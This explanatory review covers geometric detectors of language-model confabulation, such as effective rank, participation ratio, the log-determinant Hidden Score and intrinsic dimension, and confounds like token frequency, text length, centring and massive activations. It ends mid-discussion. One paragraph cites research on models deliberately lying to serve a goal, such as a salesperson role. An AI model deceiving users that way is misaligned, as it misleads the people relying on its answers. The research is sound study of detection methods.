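# Detecting confabulation from hidden-state geometry in language models, and the token-frequency confounds that can mimic it

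## What confabulation is and why hidden states might reveal it

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Confabulation is fluent, specific output that such a model makes up and presents as fact. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, asked Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta, about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which does not exist. The answer read like a medical leaflet, listing headaches, facial pain and numbness in the arms or legs, and included an abbreviation for the disorder.

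A reader could not tell from the wording of that answer that it was invented, so some researchers look for signs inside the model instead. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which anyone who runs an open model can record. Geometric detectors treat each list as an arrow in a space of thousands of dimensions and measure the shape the arrows form together, mainly how many directions they spread over. Researchers hope this shape differs between answers the model recalls and answers it invents.

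### Confabulation among other kinds of error

"Hallucination" is a more common word than "confabulation" and covers much more. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Other papers use it for contradictions of a source document, faulty reasoning and even admissions of uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

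"Confabulation" comes from clinical work on memory, where it refers to the false stories that some patients with brain damage tell, without meaning to deceive, to fill gaps in what they remember. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, prefers the term to "hallucination" for language models because "hallucination" implies a false perception, whereas a model reconstructs an answer from patterns.

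Sources also disagree about the narrower term, "confabulation." NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency, applies it to everything people loosely call hallucination, including output that contradicts the prompt. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, restrict it to claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices). In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. Kim and colleagues nearly reverse this definition, counting an error as a confabulation only if the model stays wrong, and never voices doubt, under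 every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting they try. The Sotorasib error would not qualify, because asking again can produce the right answer.

Some cases count as confabulation under any definition. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Experiments on hidden states mostly study similar cases, in which a model makes claims about a person, place or thing it has no information on.

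The reasoning behind geometric detection applies to confabulation but not to repeated misconceptions or deliberate falsehoods. *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for general readers, notes that the false claim that vaccines cause autism appears so often in training text that a model may absorb it as a pattern. A model that repeats this claim is recalling something, and there is no obvious reason why recalling a popular falsehood should produce different hidden states from recalling a truth. For deliberate falsehood, *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) uses the term "lying", meaning that a model has the true answer but gives a false one to serve some goal, such as selling a product when playing a salesperson. A detector of missing knowledge would not catch these lies because the model has the knowledge.

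### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is often three or four characters long, though very common strings get their own token. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that Kazei studies, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Names tend to split into several tokens. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) found that athletes' names took two to eight tokens in the smaller models of Bielik, a Polish model family, and four to eleven in the larger ones, which split text differently.

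The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers in the case of Qwen3-1.7B. The vectors then go through a stack of layers (28 in that model), and each layer revises them. The vector that a model holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Huan and colleagues write the revision as a sum:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ is the output of the MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. At the input to the first layer, the vector for the last piece of a surname depends only on that piece and perhaps its position. In later layers, it also depends on the first name and the rest of the question.

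A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. At the end of it, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and runs again. The first pass covers only the prompt. During this pass, Kazei records the hidden state of the last prompt token at the input and after each layer, which gives 29 vectors and nearly 60,000 numbers per question. A token's hidden state can draw only on that token and those before it, so only the last one can reflect the entire question. No answer exists yet, so the recorded states cannot reflect the model's own words. Ardoin and colleagues compared several positions and got their best detection from the state just before the first answer token. They take this as evidence that confabulation is mainly a reaction to the question, and that the rest of the answer follows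 from it. Other detectors read the tokens of the answer, or of several answers.

### The idea that recall is concentrated and invention spread out

The intuition behind geometric detection is that recalling a stored fact should involve a compact, selective pattern of activity, while inventing one should spread activity across the network because there is no particular fact to retrieve. Brzezinka calls these two states localized and delocalized, terms from the physics of disordered materials, where a wave may stay trapped in one region or extend through the whole sample. Brzezinka offers the comparison only as a motivating analogy.

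Within a single vector, "spread" describes whether a few entries are large or many are middling. Across a set of vectors, such as the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer, it describes whether the vectors lie along a few directions or many. Measures of this second kind of spread are called measures of effective dimensionality, and they count how many directions carry a substantial share of the variation. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies one of them to hidden states from several sampled answers and different layers. If a model has one fact to report, its answers should mean much the same each time, and their vectors should point in similar directions. If it is guessing, both the meanings and the directions should vary more.

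All of this is a hypothesis, and Brzezinka warns that the naive version, in which the whole network becomes active when the model lacks an answer, is almost certainly false. For any given token, switching off most of the network's attention units and MLP parameters has little effect on the output, whether or not the model has the answer. Any real difference between the two cases must therefore be one of degree. Earlier work also traced the recognition of known names to a few specific directions inside models, and averaging over the whole model could easily hide such a signal.

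The opposite prediction is also defensible. A famous footballer is associated with clubs, goals, team-mates and transfer fees, and these associations might well occupy more directions than an unfamiliar name does. We can't tell from theory alone which kind of name should occupy more.

The general idea of examining a model's internal representations has better support. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 existing methods on two models and found that signals from internal representations were more informative about confabulations, under their strict definition, than signals from the output. This finding does not show whether the useful information lies in the amount of spread or in something else that the hidden states encode.

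### How researchers test it

The usual experiment starts with two sets of prompts, one about things the model should know and one about things it cannot know. Ardoin and colleagues ask about the purpose of insulin, then ask the same kind of question about proteins that do not exist. They do the same for seven other categories, including airports, celebrities and legal matters. Brzezinka uses 42 famous, 42 obscure but real and 42 invented names in each of four fields (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), with identical wording around every name in a field. The researcher runs a forward pass on each prompt, records the model's internal activity, and uses a formula to reduce the recording to one number per prompt. The researcher then checks whether the numbers differ between the two sets.

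Both of these designs assign the basic label to the prompt rather than the answer. A model may say that it has never heard of an invented protein, and the item still counts as fabricated even though the model did not confabulate. Kazei avoids this by having a second call to a language model grade each answer as correct, wrong or a refusal, but the labels then depend on the grader.

Many studies also train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the label from the hidden states. Training can pick whichever direction best separates the labelled examples, while a geometric measure is fixed in advance and needs no labels, so it has much less room to adapt. Brzezinka therefore treats the probe's result as an upper bound on how well a straight-line division of the hidden states can separate the labels.

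The standard summary of such a test is the AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose three fabricated items score 9, 7 and 4 on some measure of spread, and three factual items score 6, 3 and 2. The fabricated item scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 4 against 6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Perfect separation gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so changing the 9 to 900 would not affect it.

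Two reporting practices can make an AUROC misleading. The first is to report whichever is larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, as Brzezinka does. An AUROC of 0.1, which means that the measure separates the groups well but in the unexpected direction, would then appear as 0.9. This is reasonable for testing whether the groups differ, but it does not show that the invented items were more spread out, as the hypothesis predicts. The second is to report the best layer out of several dozen. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels at random and picked the best layer again each time, the AUROC still averaged about 0.65, and the top 5% of shuffles exceeded 0.70. With 84 items in a comparison, 0.5 is therefore too low a baseline for the best layer.

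### Robert Lewandowski and Roman Lewandowicz

Robert Lewandowski is a world-famous Polish footballer, and "Roman Lewandowicz" is Brzezinka's example of a plausible invented Polish name. Suppose a measure of spread separates names of the first kind from names of the second almost perfectly. The model may know about the first group and not the second. But "Robert Lewandowski" also appears very often in ordinary text and "Roman Lewandowicz" hardly ever, and a network may respond differently to a rare string whether or not any knowledge or falsehood is involved. The AUROC alone cannot distinguish these two explanations.

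"Rare" can refer to low token frequency, low combination frequency or low entity familiarity. Token frequency is how often a single token occurs in the training text. An invented name can consist entirely of frequent tokens, since "Roman" is an ordinary word in several languages and many Polish surnames end in "-wicz". Combination frequency is how often the whole sequence occurs, which is close to zero for an invented name even if its parts are common. Entity familiarity is a property of the model rather than the text. It is how well the model has learned to recognise a named person, place or thing, whether or not the model can state true facts about it.

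A model's familiarity with an entity usually increases with how often the entity's name appears in the training text, because models learn to recognise what they encounter often. But a frequent name need not identify a particular person. "Jan Kowalski", the Polish counterpart of "John Smith", is one example. Familiarity can also differ between two models of different sizes trained on the same text. The frequency of a single token can affect the vector that enters the first layer, whereas the frequency of a combination can have an effect only after attention has combined information from its tokens.

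Matching famous and invented names for length, or even for token frequency, does not control for how often the tokens occur together. Comparing famous names with those of obscure real people helps partly. Brzezinka found that famous names separate from obscure real ones about as sharply as from invented ones, so the oddity of made-up strings cannot be the main source of the signal. But obscure people's names are also rare token combinations, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a name's frequency from that of the model's familiarity with the person.

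Token frequency is a more serious confound for some kinds of confabulation than for others. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes made-up answers that people wrote to questions they could not answer. One of them, about the rules for an American retirement account, invents a flat 15% withdrawal tax but uses ordinary terms such as "contributions", "distributions" and "adjusted gross income". The answer contains no rare words that could be mistaken for a sign of confabulation, whereas studies that use invented names do face that risk.

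Rarity is also one of the causes of confabulation, so an experimenter cannot treat it only as noise to remove. Kalai and colleagues recover an earlier result about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. The result is that, after initial training, a model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at that stage. Comparing only facts that are well attested in the training text would avoid the rarity problem, but it would also leave out many of the questions on which models confabulate.

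## Measures of how many directions hidden states occupy

The ordinary rank of a matrix is almost useless for hidden states because it counts every direction in which the rows vary, however slightly. Twenty tokens with slightly different vectors will nearly always have a rank of 20, even if the vectors barely vary along 19 of those directions. Measures of effective dimensionality instead weight directions by how much the vectors vary along them. Del Giudice (2020) describes the result as an equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with the same variance along each. A value of 3 means that the variance is about as spread out across directions as in a set of vectors that varies equally along three.

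### Singular values and the measures built on them

The hidden states of $n$ tokens form a matrix $H$, with one row per token and one column for each of the $d$ numbers in a hidden state. For any direction, we can measure how far each row extends along it, square those lengths and add them up. The direction with the largest total is the first singular direction, and the square root of its total is the first singular value, $\sigma_1$. Repeating the search among directions perpendicular to the first gives $\sigma_2$, and so on. The squares $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2$ are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix $G = HH^\top$, which contains the dot products between every pair of rows. These eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squared lengths of the rows.

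Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), turn the singular values into shares of their sum and take the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are distributed. If $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $k$. It never exceeds the ordinary rank. Roy and Vetterli, who worked in signal processing, wanted a version of rank that varies smoothly. One of their examples is a four-by-four matrix with an adjustable correlation between its rows. Its ordinary rank is 4 unless the correlation is perfect, but its effective rank falls from 4 at zero correlation to about 3.1 at 0.5 and 1.5 at 0.9.

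Matrix entropy uses the same formula on the squared singular values and usually leaves out the exponential:

$$q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad \text{matrix entropy} = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

The participation ratio also starts from the eigenvalues:

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe the participation ratio as a soft count of nonzero eigenvalues. If there are $D$ equal nonzero eigenvalues, it equals $D$. Adding a tiny eigenvalue barely changes it but raises the rank to $D+1$. They cite earlier work which found that when the participation ratio is about $k$, the $k$ largest eigenvalues typically account for 70–80% of the variance.

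Stable rank compares the total with the largest eigenvalue alone:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) scores a text for hallucination with a closely related measure, also called the D-Score. It counts the singular values that are at least $1/\tau$ times the largest, $\sigma_1$, where the researcher sets the threshold $\tau$. Each singular value counted adds at least $\sigma_1^2/\tau^2$ to the sum of squared singular values, so the D-Score cannot exceed $\tau^2$ times the stable rank.

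### Two spectra compared

A matrix's list of singular values is called its spectrum. Suppose one matrix has the spectrum 10, 1, 1, 1 and another has 10, 5, 5, 5. Both have an ordinary rank of 4, with one dominant direction and three weaker ones.

| Measure | 10, 1, 1, 1 | 10, 5, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Exponential of matrix entropy | 1.18 | 3.17 |
| Participation ratio | 1.06 | 2.58 |
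| Stable rank | 1.03 | 1.75 |

For the first spectrum, the stable rank is $(100+1+1+1)/100 = 1.03$ and the participation ratio is $103^2/(100^2+1+1+1) = 1.06$. The shares used for the effective rank are 10/13, 1/13, 1/13 and 1/13. Their entropy is 0.79, so the effective rank is $e^{0.79}$, or about 2.2.

All four measures rank the second spectrum as more spread out, but they disagree about the first, which has one direction by stable rank and more than two by effective rank. The difference arises because eigenvalues are squared singular values. A direction with a tenth of the largest singular value has only a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue, so it contributes almost nothing to any measure that uses eigenvalues. The order of the rows in the table holds for every matrix, so effective rank is never the smallest of the four and stable rank is never the largest. Interpreting a value such as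 2 therefore requires knowing which measure produced it.

Which of two matrices is more spread out can also depend on the measure. If confabulation added many directions with small singular values to a model's hidden states, effective rank might increase while stable rank hardly changed.

### Volume and the log-determinant

The determinant of the Gram matrix is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the token vectors. The volume is large when the vectors are long and point in very different directions, and it is zero if any of them is a combination of the others. Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens gives

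$$\frac{1}{n}\log\det G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\lambda_i$$

Sriramanan and colleagues (2024) call this quantity the Hidden Score in *LLM-Check* and use it as a detector. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) describe a larger volume as a sign of a more diffuse representation, much like a larger matrix entropy.

The log-determinant is sensitive to the smallest values in the spectrum, while rank-type measures such as the stable rank depend mostly on the largest. The log-determinant is 1.15 for the spectrum 10, 1, 1, 1 and 3.57 for 10, 5, 5, 5. If the last 5 in the second spectrum shrinks to 0.01, because one token's vector has become almost a linear combination of the others, the log-determinant drops to 0.46, but the stable rank only falls from 1.75 to 1.50. One near-duplicate token can therefore outweigh all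 the others in the log-determinant.

### Local dimension from nearest neighbours

Singular values describe straight directions, and a wire bent into a coil extends in three of them. A single number is still enough to locate a point on the wire, so its local intrinsic dimension is 1. Estimates of this dimension rely on how the number of points within a distance $r$ of a given point grows with $r$. In an evenly populated region of dimension $d$, that number grows in proportion to $r^d$.

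The simplest estimator, TwoNN, needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, give the distribution of their ratio:

$$\mu = \frac{r_2}{r_1}, \qquad \Pr(\mu \le t) = 1 - t^{-d} \quad \text{for } t \ge 1$$

The average of $\log\mu$ is therefore $1/d$, so dividing 1 by the observed average gives an estimate of the dimension. The second neighbour is typically 41% farther away than the first in two dimensions, but only 7% farther in ten, where most of the space around a point lies close to the edge of its neighbourhood.

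Estimates of intrinsic dimension depend on the size of the neighbourhood. Noise spreads the points in every direction, which makes the estimate too high in small neighbourhoods, and curvature distorts it in larger ones. TwoNN greatly overestimated the true dimension when Chun and colleagues tested it on synthetic data with added noise. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) use a generalisation of TwoNN called GRIDE, which compares the distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours. They vary $k$ and look for a range over which the estimate stays stable. For five language models whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers each, they found intrinsic dimensions of the order of ten.

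Local and linear measures of dimension can differ widely for the same vectors. Pedashenko and colleagues found a local dimension of about 10 for the tokens of a text, using an estimator based on the shortest network of lines that joins all the points. Other evidence in their study pointed to about 60 linear dimensions, which suggests that the points lie on a strongly curved surface. They excluded texts shorter than 150 tokens because the estimates were unstable below that length. A one-sentence answer is far too short to give a reliable estimate on its own, so a detector would have to draw neighbouring points from a larger collection of texts.

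### Spread within a single vector

A matrix with one row has a rank of 1, so every rank-type measure gives 1 for a single hidden state. To get a useful number from one vector, Brzezinka looks at how its size is distributed over its entries. The vector comes from inside the MLP at the last token of the prompt, and each entry $a_i$ is the activation of one of the MLP's internal units, or neurons. The two measures are the inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the activation entropy $S$:

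$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The name can be confusing because a high IPR means that activity is concentrated, whereas a high participation ratio means that it is spread out. Dividing 1 by the IPR gives an effective number of active neurons, which is 1.06 for four neurons with activations 10, 1, 1 and 1. The arithmetic is the same as for the participation ratio of the first spectrum, but here it counts neurons rather than directions.

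The IPR depends on the choice of axes because it measures how activity is spread across individual neurons. The vector (1, 0) has one active neuron, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length and two active neurons. Singular values do not change under rotation, so neither does the effective rank, as Roy and Vetterli prove. The IPR is therefore meaningful only to the extent that individual neurons are meaningful units. A model could represent "I know this person" as a direction spread across thousands of neurons, and the IPR might register it weakly or not at all.

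### The same layers can look compressed or expanded

Findings about the middle layers of Llama 3 8B appear to conflict. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that matrix entropy drops to about 0.02 bits in these layers, which means that the hidden states lie almost entirely along one direction. Cheng and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension in the same model peaks in the early to middle layers.

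Much of the contradiction arises because the rows of the two matrices represent different things. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stack the tokens of one text, so they measure how much the hidden state varies from token to token within a text. They include the first token, which dominates the result. Cheng and colleagues take only the last token from each of 10,000 short extracts, so they measure how much the hidden state varies from text to text. The two studies also use different estimators, but Chun and colleagues found a middle-layer rise in last-token states from a Llama 3 model using the participation ratio, a linear measure.

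Work on confabulation uses four kinds of data, and each supports a different conclusion:

- **The tokens of one text.** Raimondi and colleagues measure this matrix, as does *LLM-Check*. The result describes how the hidden state moves as the model reads or writes.
- **Several sampled answers to one question.** Wang and colleagues build such a matrix, as mentioned earlier, and so does EigenScore, another detector. The result describes how much the answers differ from each other.
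- **Many prompts.** The result is one number for the whole collection. It can show that a hundred invented names are more spread out than a hundred famous ones, but it cannot flag an individual name.
- **The neurons of one vector.** Brzezinka's IPR and activation entropy give one number per token and layer, with no comparison between tokens or answers.

An effective rank of 4 is close to the maximum for a matrix of five sampled answers, but for a 200-token text it would mean that the hidden states were concentrated in very few directions. A finding about one matrix also need not carry over to another. For example, a model could give ten very different answers about an invented footballer, which would raise the spread between answers, while each answer was short and formulaic and had little spread between its own tokens.

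### The number of rows sets a ceiling

The rank of a matrix with 12 rows cannot exceed 12, and neither can any of the rank-type measures. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge this limit for the D-Score and suggest calibrating the score separately for texts of different lengths.

Length has an effect well below the ceiling too. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the participation ratio of $n$ rows and $d$ columns drawn at random from a much larger matrix with true participation ratio $\gamma$:

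$$\frac{1}{\text{measured value}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{d} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

Suppose the true value is 50 and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A sample of 20 rows would give a measured value of about 14, and 200 rows would give about 40. The larger sample looks almost three times as spread out, although both come from the same source. Dividing by the number of rows reverses the bias, giving 0.71 for the small sample and 0.20 for the large one.

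The rule assumes centred data, rows of similar length, and large $n$, $d$ and $\gamma$. It also assumes independent rows. The tokens of a text are not independent, so the rule is only a rough guide for a single text and fits collections of prompts better. Chun and colleagues took Llama 3's last-token states for 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual formula gave estimates that were much too low, although they still followed the general rise and fall across layers.

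The participation ratio is computed from sums whose terms multiply entries from pairs of rows. The bias comes from the terms in which a row is paired with itself. The corrected estimator averages only over terms with different rows, and its results barely change with the number of sentences.

Noise, by contrast, raises the participation ratio. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examines vectors that average a token's hidden states over many contexts. Each average has a small random error in every direction, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue. The effect can be large because there are so many directions. If ten eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are 0 in a space of 1,000 dimensions, the participation ratio is 10. Adding 0.01 to all 1,000 eigenvalues raises it to about 39. In the study, the variance behind this error differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, so a comparison of two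 models could easily reflect the noise. The remedy is to split the contexts into two halves and measure only the variation they share.

The per-token log-determinant has no such ceiling and is already divided by length, but length still affects it. Each new token multiplies the determinant by the squared distance between its vector and the space that the earlier vectors span. As that space grows, later vectors from the same source tend to lie closer to it, so they add less to the log-determinant, and the per-token average falls as the text gets longer.

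### Scale and centring

Doubling every hidden state doubles every singular value and multiplies every eigenvalue by 4. The shares $p_i$ and $q_i$ stay the same, and so do effective rank, matrix entropy, participation ratio, stable rank, the D-Score and nearest-neighbour ratios. But the per-token log-determinant rises by $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The two spectra in the table differ by 2.41 on this measure, so doubling the vectors in the first matrix would close more than half of the gap. A higher Hidden Score can come from longer vectors, more varied directions or both.

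The other measures stay the same only when every row grows by the same factor. Doubling the vector of one token changes all the shares, because that token now counts for more. Scaling each row to the same length before computing the spectrum would prevent this, but would discard any information in the lengths. Raimondi and colleagues leave normalised matrices to future work.

These measures also depend on whether the data are centred, which means subtracting the average row from every row. Without centring, the first singular direction may simply point along the average. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) share a large first entry and differ only in the other two. Their eigenvalues are 400, 2 and 2, so the shared entry dominates and the stable rank is 1.01. Centring sets the first entry to zero in every vector, leaving eigenvalues of 2 and 2 and a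 stable rank of exactly 2, which reflects only how the vectors differ.

Centred and uncentred measures are both valid, but they measure different things, and an uncentred measure can change for reasons unrelated to spread. If the shared component in the example grew from 10 to 20, the uncentred stable rank would move even closer to 1, although the differences between the vectors would stay the same. Chun and colleagues distinguish two ways to centre. Subtracting each column's mean removes what all inputs share, while subtracting each row's mean removes the average activation within each input. The two methods generally give different dimensionalities.

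Column centring makes the log-determinant minus infinity unless the researcher first adds a small constant to the eigenvalues. The centred rows add up to zero, so each is a combination of the others and the determinant is zero. Centring does not affect nearest-neighbour estimates, because shifting every point by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged.

### Massive activations and clipping

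Language models produce a few activations that are vastly larger than the rest. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) summarises earlier work that found these massive activations in fixed dimensions of the hidden-state vector, mostly on the first token or on delimiters such as punctuation. Their values barely change with the input. They seem to act as a built-in bias for the attention mechanism, since models with explicit parameters for this purpose do not develop them.

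Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues show that one such token is enough to make a single singular value dominate the spectrum. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The square of the first singular value is at least as large as the total along any direction one cares to choose, so choose the direction of the first token. That token contributes $M$, and each of the others contributes whatever part of its squared length lies along the same direction. Writing $\alpha$ for the share of $R$ that does so gives

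$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

The total of all the eigenvalues is $M + R$, so the stable rank is at most $(M+R)/(M+\alpha R)$, which is never more than $1 + R/M$. In the models studied, the length of the first token's vector jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If the vectors of a 100-token text are all perpendicular and equally long, every rank-type measure is 100. If the first vector is then made 1,000 times as long as the others, the stable rank falls to 1.0001 and the participation ratio to 1.0002. Effective rank, which doesn't square the singular values, falls slightly less, to about 2.0.

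To test the explanation in Llama 3 8B, the researchers removed the first layer's MLP output for only the first token. The massive activation no longer formed, and matrix entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. In Pythia 410M, they capped the largest value in the first token's vector, and entropy rose as they lowered the cap. The same imbalance arises differently in Gemma 7B, where the first token's vector is long from the start and the other vectors shrink.

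A measure computed at a middle layer with the first token included is therefore close to a measure of $R/M$. Since $M$ is nearly constant and $R$ is a sum over the other tokens, the result gradually increases with text length, regardless of how varied the hidden states are. Leaving out the first token removes most of this effect, but delimiters can also cause it.

The usual remedy for outliers within a single vector is clipping, which replaces every value above a limit with that limit. Suppose 999 of 1,000 neurons have an activation of 1 and the last has an activation of 100. The effective number of active neurons is 1.2. Clipping the top 1% to the level of the rest raises it to 1,000. Brzezinka clips at the 99th percentile to keep a few large activations from dominating the count.

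Brzezinka tested how much the choice of clipping percentile matters on the smallest Bielik model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, by comparing the 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles with no clipping. Each measure, at its best layer, separated famous from invented athletes at every setting, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.94. The 99th percentile gave the best results, and the best layer changed with the setting. At layer 22, activation entropy had reached an AUROC of about 0.95 in the main experiment, but it scored 0.51, no better than guessing, with clipping at the 95th percentile and 0.73 with no clipping. The overall signal in this model therefore does not depend on one clipping level, but a claim that the signal is found at a particular layer might.

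## Scoring one answer from the spread of its token states

Some detectors score a single finished answer from one forward pass over the question and answer together. They don't need to sample more answers or consult outside sources. The model that processes the text can be different from the one that generated the answer, so an open model can check a closed model's output.

The Hidden Score, local intrinsic dimension and the D-Score are all based on the expectation that hallucinated answers are more spread out than correct ones. A detector called D²HScore is based on the opposite expectation, that hallucinated answers are less spread out.

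### Volume of the token states

The Hidden Score is the log-determinant of the token vectors divided by the number of tokens, and a high value counts as a sign of hallucination. In *LLM-Check*, Sriramanan and colleagues note that a model that gives a false answer can often give the true one when asked again. They infer that the model is sensitive to the difference and that its hidden states should reflect this when it reads the false version. This argument supports expecting some difference in the hidden states, but it doesn't explain why the volume should be larger rather than smaller for a false answer.

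The main test uses FAVA-Annotation, a collection of model-written passages in which people marked the errors. A passage counts as hallucinated if it contains any marked error. On 167 passages with errors and 167 without, the Hidden Score reached an AUROC of 0.584 with Llama-2-7B, 0.582 with Vicuna-7B and 0.571 with Llama-3-8B, each at its best layer.

Chance could produce figures almost this high. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels of 84 items, the best layer averaged an AUROC of about 0.65. Random variation in an AUROC shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so it should be about half as large with 334 items, which would put the best layer's chance average near 0.575. The comparison is rough because Brzezinka also counted separation in the unexpected direction. Sriramanan and colleagues found that the Hidden Score performs similarly across layers, so choosing the best layer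 should inflate it less. Even so, the signal on these passages is weak.

The Hidden Score did much better on invented statements, the category closest to confabulation, than on other types of error. It reached 0.81 for invented statements on a balanced set of 120 samples, compared with 0.68 for wrong entities, 0.63 for unverifiable statements, and less than 0.6 for wrong relations and subjective statements. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds the words of a text, also did best on invented statements, at 0.69 against 0.48 to 0.60 for the other types. The invented statements therefore probably had less predictable wording, and the Hidden Score may have responded to that.

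A second dataset in *LLM-Check* comes closer to holding the wording fixed. It pairs each accurate text with a version into which a language model has inserted errors. In one pair, "The Ballad of Big Al" becomes "The Song of Big Al" and an Allosaurus becomes a Tyrannosaurus, while most of the text stays the same. On 500 such texts, the Hidden Score fell to 0.51 with Llama-2, while a score based on the model's uncertainty about each next token reached 0.77.

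We would expect this if the Hidden Score responds to the general character of a passage rather than to false claims in it. But it could also be because the matrix includes the prompt's tokens. These prompts contained several reference documents, so a few altered words made up a tiny share of the rows. The test is evidence against the Hidden Score as a detector of isolated errors, but it does not show how the score would behave on an answer that is invented throughout.

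*LLM-Check* also did poorly in later comparisons. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, tested it on three newer models and four question sets and got AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.58. Length-normalised entropy, a measure of uncertainty based on the model's output probabilities, did better in all 12 combinations. Newer detectors often keep more than one number per answer. For example, *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) describes a small trained classifier that uses peak activations, activation quantiles and differences between layers.

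The Hidden Score also changes with the form of an answer. Yeats and colleagues found that it responds strongly to irrelevance in synthetic answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that asking a model to reason step by step shifts the scores of its wrong answers and can bunch them together. The AUROC fell in 53 of 96 comparisons, so such prompts did not consistently make the Hidden Score worse at ranking answers. But a threshold chosen on short, direct answers might not work on answers that include reasoning.

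### Dimension around the last token

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, take only the hidden state of the answer's last token. They compare it with the last-token states of other answers and estimate the dimension of the region around it:

$$\frac{1}{m} = \text{average of } \log(Q_T / Q_j) \text{ over } j = 1, \dots, T-1$$

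Here $m$ is the estimated dimension, $Q_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, and $T$ is the number of neighbours (500 in the main experiments). As with TwoNN, neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension. If the logarithms average 0.1, the estimate is 10. A refined version corrects for uneven density around the point.

Scoring a new answer takes one forward pass and a stored collection of other answers. The score describes where the answer lies among those answers, not how its own tokens are spread, so the same answer can get a different score when the collection changes.

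Yin and colleagues reason that correct answers are closer to ordinary human language and so have a simpler structure. They expect text with a made-up continuation to need more dimensions, because it mixes the human distribution of the prompt with the model's own. To test this, they gave a model the first half of a correct answer and let it finish. The model had answered "John Cusack" when asked who played the title role in the *Flint* films. When it was given "James", from the correct answer "James Coburn", it continued with "Garner".

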